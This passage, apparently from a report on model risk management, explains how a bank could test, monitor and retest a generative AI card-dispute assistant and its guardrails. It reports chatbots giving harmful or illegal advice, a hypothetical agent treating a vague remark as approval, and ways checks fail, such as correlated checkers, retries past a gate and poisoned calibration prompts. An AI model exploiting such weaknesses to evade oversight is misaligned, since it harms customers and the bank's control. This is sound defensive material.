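That uncertainty can be large. If the false-flag rate were 2% instead of 3%, the estimate would rise to 5.1%, and if it were 5%, the estimate would fall to 1.3%. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. It correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Three errors in 94 is about 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.7% and 9%. A bank with a labelled sample of that size couldn't tell whether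 its assistant met a 1% limit.

The correction also fails if the grader is too weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the grader is barely more likely to flag a failure than a good answer, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. If the grader flags nothing, as with the coffee orders, the estimate is zero or below no matter how many failures there are.

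When the failure rate is near 1%, the bank can get a better estimate by having people read every flagged answer. If they confirm 31 real failures among the 60 flags, and the grader catches 80% of failures, the total is about 31 ÷ 0.80, or 39. This method doesn't depend on the false-flag rate, but it still needs a good estimate of the catch rate. To find 70 failures for that estimate, the bank would have to label about 7,000 random answers. The bank can plant errors instead, but these may be easier to spot than natural ones.

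### Comparing the results with the limits and with a simpler system

The validators should compare the upper bound, not the observed rate, with the limit. If an assistant gives 15 false answers in 2,000 cases, its observed rate is 0.75%, but this result doesn't show that it meets the 1% limit, because the test allowed only 12.

To find weak spots, Sudjianto and colleagues break the results down by topic, by type of question and by combinations of the two. This might show, for example, that the assistant handles simple questions about foreign payments well but not those that need two rules. But with 20 topics and four types of question, 2,000 cases leave only 25 for each combination. Even a perfect score on 25 cases gives an upper bound of about 11% on the error rate, and a few combinations will look bad by chance. The validators should treat a bad score as a reason to test that combination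 further.

The bank should also benchmark the system against simpler methods to see whether a generative model justifies its complexity, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend. For example, it could compare the card-dispute assistant with a menu of fixed answers.

Sanctions screening is a good example because the right answer is usually clear. Banks compare the names of their customers and payees with lists of sanctioned people and organisations. Traditional "fuzzy" matching looks for similar spellings and produces many false alarms. In a Federal Reserve study, *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, language models produced 92% fewer false alarms than the best fuzzy method and detected 11% more matches, but they were more than 10,000 times slower on average. A combined system that sent only the uncertain cases to a language model was as accurate as a language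 model alone and nearly twice as fast.

*Generative artificial intelligence in model risk management*, Maheshwari's paper in the *Journal of Risk Model Validation*, describes the validation of a real system of this kind, which uses a language model to reduce the number of sanctions alerts. Maheshwari leads model risk control for legal and compliance at a large US bank. The validation measures prompt variance, stability and human alignment. These are presumably how much the verdict changes when the prompt does, how often the system repeats its verdict, and how often people agree with it.

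The case study concludes that generative AI improved precision and made decisions easier to audit under the bank's existing governance. The paper's summary gives no figures, so the Federal Reserve study is better evidence of how much a language model can help, but it tests the models' matching and not a bank's validation process. Both cases are easier than the card-dispute assistant because a sanctions alert has a yes-or-no answer. Human alignment matters most of the three measures, provided the people are right, because a system can be stable and still wrong.

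### Removing one control at a time

The full test shows whether the assistant meets its limits but not which controls are responsible. To find out, the validators switch off one control in a test copy, run the same cases again and compare the results. The cases should include legitimate requests, because removing a filter also shows how many good answers it was blocking.

This comparison can need more precise grading than the main test. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected a grader's results separately for two versions of a test. The corrected difference between them could have been anywhere from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points, so it didn't show which version scored higher. In another comparison in the paper, changing seven of 600 labels would have eliminated the difference. The bank can reduce this problem by having people grade every case whose verdict changes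 when the control is turned off.

#### Why two filters can do less than expected

Suppose the assistant writes 10,000 in-scope answers and 500 of them (5%) are false. A claim checker catches 80% of the false answers, leaving 100. The bank then adds a second checker that also catches 80% of false answers when tested alone. If it catches 80% of the remaining 100, only 20 will reach customers. But it may catch a smaller share, because the first checker has already removed the easy ones and the rest may be just as hard for the second to detect.

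| Controls in use | False answers that reach customers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 500 | 5% |
| Either checker alone | 100 | 1% |
| Both, if the second catches 80% of what the first misses | 20 | 0.2% |
| Both, if the second catches 20% of what the first misses | 80 | 0.8% |

The second checker can have an 80% catch rate on its own and still catch only 20% of what the first one misses. If it catches 380 of the 400 false answers that the first checker catches, and 20 of the 100 that it doesn't, its total is 400 out of 500. The correct calculation therefore uses the second checker's miss rate on what the first one lets through:

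remaining rate = error rate × first miss rate × second miss rate on what remains

In the two cases, this gives 5% × 20% × 20%, or 0.2%, and 5% × 20% × 80%, or 0.8%.

This kind of overlap is likely when two checkers run on the same foundation model or read the same retrieved documents. If the search returns last year's dispute rules, both will approve last year's deadline. This is a small-scale version of the aggregate risk the Federal Reserve describes. A second check that works differently, such as software that calculates the deadline from the payment date, is more likely to catch errors the first one missed.

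Overlap can also make useful controls look unnecessary. When the second checker catches only 20% of the errors the first one misses, switching off either checker raises the error rate from 0.8% to 1%, but switching off both raises it to 5%. Someone who saw only the results of switching off one at a time might decide that the bank needs neither. The validators should therefore also test the assistant with both checkers off. With both on, they can send every answer to each checker and record both verdicts to count how many of the first one's misses the second one catches.

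The grader can overlap with the filters in the same way. Suppose the grader catches 80% of false answers in general but only 20% of those that get past the claim checker, because both use the same model. If 1% of the answers that reach customers are false, the grader will flag about 3.2% of answers, nearly all of them wrongly. A correction based on the 80% catch rate would then give an estimate of about 0.2% false answers, a fifth of the true rate. To avoid this, the bank should measure the grader's catch rate on answers that have passed through the filters.

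## Monitoring the system and validating it again after changes

A validation result applies only to the configuration that the validators froze. Once the card-dispute assistant is in use, its developers will edit the prompt, the vendor will replace the model, and customers will ask about things that nobody tested. The Federal Reserve links the timing and frequency of validation to how often a model changes and by how much. For the assistant, the bank could plan its retests like this:

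| What changes | How the bank finds out | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's model | Notice from the vendor, or odd results in a daily check | Everything, including guardrail thresholds and the automated grader's error rates |
| The system prompt | The bank's change log | Scope, wrong refusals and false answers, in both languages |
| The collection of dispute rules | The bank's change log | Questions about the changed pages, and a sample of the rest, because a new page can push an old one out of the search results |
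| A guardrail or its threshold | The change log, or notice from the supplier | Miss rate and false-block rate |
| Tools and permissions | The change log | Direct attempts at forbidden actions |
| Customers and their requests | Comparison of recent requests with the test set | New cases drawn from recent requests, and the limits themselves if volume has changed |

The rule behind the table is to repeat every test whose result could depend on the changed part. The bank should also run a fixed core set of a few hundred cases after every change, to catch side effects. For example, the reminder that Lei and colleagues added to system prompts made one model reject many in-scope questions.

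If only an output filter changes, testing takes little work because the bank can run the new filter on stored answers that people have already graded.

Small edits can add up. Ten prompt edits that each raise the rate of false answers by 0.1 percentage points would take it from 0.5% to 1.5%, but comparing each version with the one before would probably not reveal the increase. The bank should therefore compare each new version with the one the validators approved.

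### Introducing a change

The bank can control when the model changes by pinning it, which means requesting a fixed, dated version instead of the newest one. This gives validators time to test the replacement, but only until the vendor retires the old version.

Pinning the model's version also doesn't stop the vendor from changing other parts of its system, such as a content filter like the one that interfered with AstraZeneca's test. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) calls a vendor's attestation of the model version necessary but not sufficient for due diligence. The bank can run its own check by sending the same 200 questions every day and watching for a jump in refusals or wrong deadlines.

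Before a new version answers any customers, the bank can run it in shadow mode on copies of real requests, as Uber does with its classifier, and have staff compare its answers with the ones customers received. The bank must disable the new version's tools first, or both versions will open each dispute. Shadow mode is less informative about long conversations, because the customer's later messages respond to the old version's answers.

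The bank can then release the new version in stages, perhaps to 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone. This limits the damage from a bad update, but a small stage provides evidence slowly. At 1%, the new version would have about 30 in-scope conversations a day, so it would take ten days to collect the 299 cases needed to check the limit on false answers. It would receive only about ten harmful requests a month, so collecting 1,497 of those would take more than 12 years. The bank still has to run its written tests for rare harms before the first stage.

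### When a frozen threshold stops working

A guardrail can start to fail even if nobody changes it. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested this on probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. They trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each probe's threshold to block 1% of harmless prompts. Then they updated the underlying model, left the probes and thresholds unchanged, and measured the false-block rate again on the same prompts.

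The study, published in November, covered 16 updates to public models. Two of the updates were tested on two sets of prompts, which made 18 cases in total. A case counted as a failure if the false-block rate at least doubled or fell by at least half.

In the first phase, the threshold failed in 8 of 9 cases, always by blocking too much. In the worst case, the false-block rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. At that rate, the card-dispute assistant would turn away about 13,600 legitimate customers a month instead of about 900. In the second phase, the threshold failed in 3 of 9 cases. It blocked too much in two of them and let too much through in the third. After an update to Mistral 7B Instruct, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%.

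The second phase is a better guide for a bank. Six of the seven updates in the first phase turned a raw text predictor into a model that follows instructions, which is a much bigger change than a vendor would normally make to a product in use. Shire and Kim also chose the second phase's updates by a rule fixed in advance. Four of these were ordinary version updates, such as Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, and the threshold failed in two, though only narrowly in one.

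#### Why the ranking measure missed it

Developers often judge a probe by its AUROC, which here measures how reliably harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. In the worst case, AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911, and none of the 18 cases showed a larger change.

AUROC depends on the order of the scores and takes no account of the threshold. Suppose harmless prompts score 0 on average and harmful ones score 3, with both sets of scores following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then blocks 1% of the harmless prompts. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the order stays the same, but more prompts cross the threshold:

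| Change to every score | Harmless prompts blocked | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| +1.3 | 15% | 98% | 0.98 |
| −1.0 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |

These figures are invented, but the real updates had a similar effect. Shire and Kim could reproduce the change in the false-block rate to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of the second phase's measurements, using only the change in the average and spread of the harmless scores.

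#### Resetting the threshold

The bank can reset the threshold without labelling new prompts. It keeps the harmless prompts it used to set the original threshold, runs them through the updated model, and picks a new threshold that blocks 1% of them. In all nine cases of the first phase, this brought the average false-block rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02%.

The reset doesn't always restore the old catch rate. In the case with the worst rise in false blocks, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts after the reset, compared with 39.6% before the update. The bank therefore has to retest on harmful prompts too.

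The stored prompts also have to be protected from tampering. If someone slips ten high-scoring harmful prompts into a set of 1,000, those ten fill the whole 1% that the new threshold is supposed to block, so the threshold ends up above the score of every harmless prompt. In the study, probes reset this way caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

The experiments covered only models with up to 9 billion parameters and only probes that read activations. A separate text classifier, like Uber's, scores the same text the same way whichever model the assistant runs on. But the classifier's error rates also need checking, because an updated assistant may write different answers and the classifier's own model may change.

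### Breeden's case for putting monitoring first

Testing before release cannot find a fault that a later update causes. In *Model Risk Management for Large Language Models in Financial Services*, Breeden (2025) argues for giving monitoring priority even over faults present from the start. Banks should still validate a general language model, in Breeden's view, but validation "cannot assure proper functioning even at initial deployment". The model's answers depend on the context of each conversation, and customers will create contexts that no tester thought of.

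People can't read every conversation, and the research on vigilance suggests they would miss many faults if they tried. Breeden therefore proposes that a second language model check a sample of the first one's messages against written assertions, statements that must be true of any acceptable message. For the card-dispute assistant, the assertions might include "every deadline matches the current dispute rules" and "the message does not predict who will win". The software archives messages that satisfy every assertion and sends doubtful ones to a person.

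The assertions matter because a model used to check whether a message is "ethical" otherwise has to supply its own definition, and it may miss the same faults as the first model. In Beno's tests, detailed rules caught more violations than one-sentence definitions, which supports this part of the argument. But Breeden gives no error rates for the method, and a list of assertions covers only the faults somebody foresaw. Breeden also has a commercial interest, as head of a company that sells AI monitoring and, according to Point Zero Forum's *Featured speakers*, founder of another whose product replaces guardrails.

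The bank can run the same checks on its phone staff and compare their error rate with the assistant's.

Breeden makes a partial exception for systems that answer from retrieved documents, because testers can check the answers against the source. The card-dispute assistant is such a system, so the case for putting monitoring ahead of validation is weaker for it than for a general chatbot.

#### Shut-off limits and a fallback

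Monitoring achieves little if the bank can't act on the results. Breeden warns that an organisation with no replacement for a system will tend to keep using it long after discovering that it malfunctions. The bank should therefore decide in advance which results will trigger a shutdown, and keep an alternative ready. If the alternative is human staff, the bank must be able to hire and train them in time. If it is another model, that model should always handle a small share of the work, so the bank knows it still functions.

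The bank's phone lines can handle only a small fraction of the assistant's conversations, so they can't be the only fallback. A menu of fixed responses could answer common questions and leave the phones for customers close to a deadline. After a bad update, the quickest fallback is to restore the previous version of the assistant, but this won't help if the fault is in the dispute rules that both versions use.

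A shut-off limit has to allow for chance. Suppose staff check 100 random in-scope answers a day, or 700 a week, and the bank returns to the previous version if they find ten or more false answers in a week. With a true error rate of 0.5%, chance alone would trigger the limit about once in six years. If an update raised the rate to 2%, the first week's check would have an 89% chance of catching it. By the end of that week, customers would have received about 420 false answers, and about 21 customers would have suffered harm if, as the bank estimates, 5% of false answers cause harm. Monitoring works reasonably well here because the bank can find most of those customers and pay them back.

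Monitoring works much less well for rule-breaking answers. Suppose the update also makes the assistant comply with 3% of harmful requests, or about seven a week. Half of these cause harm, so the bank would have three or four privacy breaches or frauds in a week, although it had decided to tolerate only one a month. If staff check one conversation in 30, they have about a one in five chance of seeing any of the seven. A test before release with 1,497 harmful requests would have produced about 45 failures without harming anyone.

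### Tessa and harm that cannot be undone

Tessa was a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered to people at risk of an eating disorder. There was better evidence for it than for most chatbots. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a trial in which 700 women at high risk either used the chatbot or went on a waiting list. After six months, concern about weight and shape had fallen slightly more in the chatbot group than in the waiting-list group, and the chatbot group's odds of not having an eating disorder were about twice as high.

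Tessa's developers had monitored it closely too. In this version, people had written all the replies in advance, and an algorithm chose among some of them based on the tone of the user's message. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how seven reviewers read transcripts every month for six months, covering up to 52,129 user comments. They found, for example, that Tessa had answered a user who described hating their appearance and having no friends with "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" The team rewrote such replies, and later transcripts contained only minor errors. The reading took no more than 60 hours in total.

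According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), the vendor, Cass, then added a feature in a 2022 "systems upgrade" that let Tessa generate new answers. Cass's chief executive said that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive said that Cass never told the charity about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. The trial provided no evidence about the generated answers.

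In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. The chatbot went on to recommend losing one to two pounds a week and eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than the body uses. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving Maxwell's screenshots.

NEDA responded quickly, but it had already received warnings. Michigan Public reports that NEDA passed on a complaint about Tessa's advice on "unhealthy" snacks in October 2022, and Cass said NEDA reported an unsuitable generated answer early in 2023. Cass fixed each reply. As far as the published accounts show, neither complaint prompted anyone to validate the whole system again, although NEDA should have realized from the generated answer that it no longer had the chatbot the researchers had tested.

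NEDA told VentureBeat (*Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm*) that only 0.1% of more than 25,000 recent messages were "off messaging". That would be about 25 messages. At the original reviewers' speed, one person could have read all 25,000 in about 12 hours, but by then someone with an eating disorder might have followed the chatbot's advice, and correcting the reply would not have undone that. Any tester might have asked Maxwell's opening question, so a short test of the new feature could well have found the problem before release.

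A contract can give the buyer that chance by requiring the vendor to announce changes and wait for approval. The buyer also needs to protect its fallback. NEDA was closing its human helpline when it disabled its chatbot, Tessa, indefinitely. It denied that Tessa was meant to replace the helpline, and said it would not relaunch the chatbot until it had fixed the problems.

### MyCity and errors that nobody reports

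New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. In March 2024, journalists at The Markup and THE CITY reported that the chatbot told employers they could take a share of workers' tips, which is illegal, and told landlords they could reject tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which is illegal with rare exceptions. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024), the mayor, Eric Adams, kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. The city added a warning not to use its answers as legal or professional advice, but the chatbot still said yes when asked whether it could be used for professional business advice.

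Users are unlikely to report errors like these. If the system wrongly tells an employer that taking workers' tips is legal, the employer has no reason to complain, and the workers who lose the money never see the conversation.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) shows how little the city could learn from complaints. In July and August 2025, people asked the chatbot more than 2,200 questions but rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The technology office divided the negative ratings by the total number of answers to get a negative feedback rate of about 2.25%, which assumes that everyone who didn't rate an answer was satisfied. The auditors pointed out that 71% of the people who gave a rating were unhappy. Neither figure measures how often the chatbot was wrong, because people who rate answers may differ from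 those who don't, and a satisfied user may have received a false answer. The city would have learned more from having experts grade 100 randomly chosen answers than it did from the 70 ratings.

The city office that ran the chatbot also wrote weekly monitoring reports and claimed over 95% accuracy. The auditors calculated that accuracy in August would have been between 84.8% and 92.7% if the office had divided by the number of questions asked. The office's August report recorded no inconsistent answers, but when the auditors asked the same question about business rubbish collection twice, the chatbot first said it had no information and then gave a detailed answer. A bank could avoid some of these problems by having people outside the development team draw the sample and grade it, as effective challenge requires.

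The city had also widened the chatbot's scope in March 2025 to cover government services in general, a year after the reports of wrong legal answers. When the auditors recommended structured tests to find the chatbot's flaws, the technology office disagreed and said it already ran them. It supplied as evidence a one-page summary of a test from 2023, before the city widened the scope.

In January 2026, the city's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of his transition team had read the news coverage and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. The city, which was trying to close a $12 billion budget gap, took it down by 4 February, 22 months after the first reports.

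## Whether restrictions can replace validation

All this testing and retesting takes a lot of work, and some people would rather put the effort into restricting the model. They argue that restrictions can replace evidence about a foundation model, because its other abilities stop mattering once prompts, filters and permissions confine it to one task. If customers can use the card-dispute assistant only for card disputes, for example, the bank doesn't need to know how well the model diagnoses illness. Nor does it need to know how often the model produces unacceptable outputs if the restrictions stop all of them.

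### The case for restrictions

Engineers already build some safety-critical machines this way. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a complex, unverified controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine. A simpler, verified monitor detects when the machine is about to breach a safety limit and switches control to a verified backup. Engineers have to prove that the monitor, switch and backup work, but don't have to prove anything about the neural network.

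Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when this approach is sound for any source of proposed actions, including a language model. Before each step, a gate must produce a set of allowed actions, with only a small, known chance that the set includes an unsafe one. The system must be unable to take any action outside that set, and it needs a fallback that engineers have separately shown to be safe. Under these conditions, the upper limit on the risk of a safety violation stays the same even if someone swaps the model for an adversarial one.

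The bank could meet these conditions for part of the assistant's work. The bank's software could list the customer's own recent payments and let the assistant open disputes only on those. The assistant then could not open a dispute on another customer's payment, however bad its model was.

There is also a practical argument that nobody can fully validate a general model, as the AI head quoted in *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* said of foundation models. Waiting also carries risks, and Stanley argues that banks must weigh the risk of going without a model as well as the risk of using one. Stanley's example is Anthropic's Mythos, which can find software vulnerabilities at machine speed. Attackers are probably already using similar tools against banks without validating them first.

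The Federal Reserve allows banks to use a model, within limits, before validation is complete, which gives this argument some support. But this allowance applies only when the bank still intends to finish validation, and it doesn't extend to generative AI.

Canada's bank regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), also allows temporary exceptions. The letter accompanying its *Guideline E-23*, which covers AI models and takes effect on 1 May 2027, says institutions may set an exceptions policy that lets them use a model for limited, specific applications before validation is complete.

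### Controlling capabilities instead of models

*Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services* (Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest published case for shifting attention away from the model. It proposes that banks govern "capabilities", such as retrieving documents with citations or calculating financial ratios. Each capability has a limited set of actions, a list of the tools and data it may use, rules that software enforces, and the evidence needed to approve it. A bank would validate each capability once and reuse most of that evidence wherever the capability appears.

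The main example is an agent that drafts a memo on whether to lend to a company. In a version that relies on prompts, the agent uses accounts that are 26 months old, although the policy allows no more than 18. It counts some earnings twice and reports a coverage ratio (earnings compared with debt payments) of 2.82 instead of 1.82. It also treats the remark "approval confirmed verbally" as permission to send the memo.

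In the governed version, software checks the date of the accounts, a calculator recomputes the ratio, and the workflow cannot release a memo without a logged approval. These checks would stop the errors described, as long as the calculator receives the right figures. But the example is hypothetical, and the paper reports no trial of the framework.

Szpruch and colleagues require tests and thresholds for every capability, and they call reliance on prompts and language-model filters an "illusion of control". They also warn that what is described as reuse may only move the work elsewhere.

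Other articles make similar arguments. *AI risk management and the shift to capability control*, a comment article in Risk.net, urges banks to reframe validation. *Governing AI execution as institutional infrastructure*, a sponsored article based on a June 2026 roundtable that Risk.net held with the technology company Cisco, describes a shift from overseeing what models produce to controlling what systems do with it. The article still treats model governance as necessary.

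### Objections and replies

#### Guardrails need validation too

Gehrmann and colleagues found that a guardrail built on a language model makes its own mistakes, so a bank that relies on one has to know its error rates. Bhattacharyya and colleagues say banks should periodically test how well their controls work after launch.

A guardrail may also react to suspicious wording without following the written rule. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) audits guard models and probes for this "rule-blindness", but part of its evidence varied a lot depending on which model did the judging. A bank can check for this itself by reversing a rule and seeing whether the guardrail's verdicts change.

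Supporters of restrictions can reply that a guardrail is much easier to validate than the assistant, because it has one job and usually gives a yes-or-no answer. The bank can also use the same guardrail in many applications. This is a good reply, but the validators still have to test the guardrail as the system uses it, including any retries.

Suppose a gate wrongly admits 5% of unsafe proposals, and its errors are independent. Wan, Xie and colleagues calculate that a model making a different unsafe proposal each time has a 40% chance of getting one through within ten tries and a 92% chance within 50.

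The bank would face this problem if it had the assistant rewrite every answer that a claim checker rejected. Suppose the checker misses 20% of false answers, and the assistant has retrieved the wrong rule, so every version it writes is false. With three attempts and independent errors, the chance that a false answer reaches the customer is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The chance could be as low as 20% if the checker gives every version the same result, or as high as 60% if it never misses more than one.

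#### In-scope answers can still be wrong

Restricting a model to a task doesn't make it good at the task. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on questions with fixed answer options, which left the models little room to go off topic. The best model still got 9.5% of the questions wrong.

In the Simplex approach, a poor controller makes the system switch to its backup more often but doesn't make the system unsafe. This works when engineers can define "unsafe" without knowing the best action, for example as flying below a certain height. But a gate can catch a wrong dispute deadline only if it has the correct one to compare against, and then the software could supply the deadline itself. For questions the software can't answer, the bank needs evidence that the model's answers are good enough.

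Controls can reduce errors. *A global governance framework for generative artificial intelligence in financial risk management*, by Sharma, reports a pilot on 100 excerpts from public documents, separate from the results withheld as confidential. Structured governance cut the hallucination rate from 14.2% to 3.1%. The pilot used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the rates may not hold for current models. But 3.1% would be three times the card-dispute assistant's limit for false answers, and Sharma could find the remaining error rate only by testing.

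#### People disagree about the boundary

A restriction written in ordinary language leaves room for argument. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an answer in a Thai bar exam that three human examiners marked 1, 7 and 8. They disagreed about a point that the marking regulation didn't cover. Three language models marked the same answer between 5.5 and 6, but their agreement doesn't settle how the regulation should have dealt with that point.

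The bank can reduce such disputes with a default rule and a record of past decisions. It can also draw some boundaries in software where people can't reasonably disagree, such as whether a payment is on the customer's own card. Whether a sentence counts as legal advice is still open to argument.

Even where everyone agrees on the boundary, the gate may lack the facts to apply it. Wan, Xie and colleagues prove a limit for two situations that call for different decisions about the same action:

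wrongly admitted + wrongly blocked + distinguishability ≥ 1

The first two terms are the gate's error rates in the two situations. Distinguishability runs from 0, when the gate can't tell the situations apart at all, to 1, when it always can. An honest customer and a dishonest one may send the same message about a missing parcel. In that case, a gate that blocks 5% of honest claims must admit at least 95% of dishonest ones. A better model reading the same message would leave that minimum at 95%, but delivery records that raised distinguishability to 0.9 would lower it to 5%.

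#### Similar controls can fail together

A second checker adds less protection when it makes the same mistakes as the first, as the earlier calculation with two claim checkers showed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies built them.

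Adding more models may not help much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent judges. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best model alone. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, the specialised decision model that Beno also tested.

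Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim:

shared misses = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two checkers' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the miss rates are 10% and 5% and the errors are uncorrelated, 0.5% of false claims get past both checkers. With a correlation of 0.3, about 2.5% do.

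Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models. Up to 37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false. That share would be much lower among a good assistant's answers, because the test paired each true claim with a false opposite. Choosing the two models from different families made little difference. The rate of shared misses fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

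The best way to guard against checks failing together is to use ones that work in different ways. *GURU* (2026) cites nuclear plants, where varied software designs are the established defence because identical copies share faults. *JuryProbe* (2026) identifies approvals that several AI judges may have got wrong together and sends them to be checked against sources.

Gorbett and colleagues also offer a test that needs no labelled answers. The bank asks both checkers about two opposite claims, such as "the customer has more than 60 days" and "the customer has 60 days or fewer". If both checkers accept both claims, they share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the test doesn't detect the error.

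#### The vendor can change the model

A vendor may replace a model after a bank has validated its restrictions around one version of it. The result of Wan, Xie and colleagues addresses this problem well, because a sound gate keeps working whichever model is behind it. But the result doesn't apply to a gate that reads the model's activations, like the probes whose thresholds failed after updates. It also doesn't cover the quality of the answers that the gate lets through.

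Financial institutions asked OSFI for a grace period to validate vendors' updates after deploying them, since they may have little control over the timing, but OSFI declined.

### Three claims that people confuse

The claim that restrictions replace validation implies that a bank needs no evidence of how well the restricted system does its task. A more modest claim is that restrictions reduce the validation needed. For example, if the assistant's login can't issue refunds, testers can confirm this with only a few direct attempts.

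A third claim is that restrictions define what is validated by determining which users, requests and outputs the tests should cover. This may not save any work. The card-dispute assistant still needs at least 1,825 test cases, although they don't have to check whether it gives good mortgage advice.

Evidence for one of these claims can look like evidence for another. A log in which the assistant declined 99% of mortgage questions is a reason to leave mortgage advice out of the tests, but it doesn't show that the assistant gets dispute deadlines right.

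Szpruch and colleagues want banks to stop treating the model as the thing they approve, but their proposal is still about reducing and defining validation. OSFI bases the intensity of a review on inherent risk, meaning the risk before any controls, so adding an output filter shouldn't make the assistant's review lighter. But inherent risk also depends on the model's business use and autonomy, so removing the assistant's ability to open disputes might make it lighter.

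OSFI also lets an institution approve a model with known weaknesses if there are compensating controls. The review first finds the weakness, and a restriction then deals with it. National Law Review's summary of the UK's 2023 principles for banks similarly lists independent validation and risk mitigants as separate duties.

### Four designs, from most to least confined

How much validation work a restriction can save depends on what the system is allowed to produce. All four designs below still need monitoring and a retest when the model changes.

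| Design | Tests that the restriction removes | What validators still have to test |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing one of five labels | Harmful text, leaked data and invented facts in the output | Accuracy for each label, messages that fit none of them, attempts to influence the choice |
| Extracting quoted passages | Invented wording | Relevance, missing passages, misleading cuts, outdated or private sources |
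| Writing free advice | Forbidden actions, if the system has no tools | Scope, harm, truth, omissions, wrong refusals, and the guardrails |
| Taking actions with tools | Long attempts to provoke actions that the permissions rule out | The permissions, the choice and order of permitted actions, and any advice the system also writes |

#### Choosing one of five labels

Suppose a model sorts incoming disputes into "charged twice", "never arrived", "faulty", "fraud" and "other", and software rejects any other output. Validating it is much like validating the loan-default model, because staff can label a sample of messages and count the errors. They need to count errors separately for each label, because if 200 of 10,000 messages concern fraud and the model misses half of them, overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point.

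The consequences of a label can also change while the list stays the same. A "fraud" label might at first only determine which team reads the message, and later trigger an automatic block on the customer's card. The bank would have to validate the new use, even if the software hadn't changed. Participants in Risk.net's roundtable described tools that began as research support and later shaped operational decisions.

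#### Extracting quoted passages

Here the software accepts a passage only if it appears word for word in the current dispute rules. This keeps out invented rules, but an accurate quotation can still mislead. If the rule is "60 days, or 120 days if a travel company has collapsed", the model could quote only "120 days". Software can prevent some of this by making the model quote whole paragraphs.

An exact match also doesn't show that the source is trustworthy. For a system that summarises new customers' identity documents, Szpruch and colleagues list failures such as choosing an outdated document, leaving out critical facts and passing on hostile text planted in a file. To measure omissions, experts can mark the important passages in a few hundred documents and count how many the system finds.

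#### Writing free advice

Restrictions reduce the need for validation least here, because a model limited to one subject can still be wrong about it in countless ways. The bank can change the task, though, by having the model advise staff instead of customers. Szpruch and colleagues put drafting for staff in the lowest of their four risk tiers, because a person decides what to do with the draft. They put external communications in the third tier, alongside support for credit decisions. If an employee checks each draft before a customer sees it, the validators also have to test how well the employee checks.

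#### Taking actions with tools

An agent with tools can do the most damage. Software can block some actions outright, such as releasing a loan memo without a logged approval, but validators still have to test the actions that the software allows. The card-dispute assistant might open a dispute on the wrong one of two similar payments, or open the same dispute twice. Testing each action separately isn't enough because, as Szpruch and colleagues acknowledge, combinations of capabilities can behave in ways that isolated tests don't reveal. An agent that can choose among ten actions at each of six steps has a million possible sequences.

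The agent's behavior may also change without breaking any rule. It might start completing tasks in fewer steps or passing fewer cases to staff. Validators can't test every sequence of actions, so they should start with those that end in something the bank can't reverse, such as a payment.
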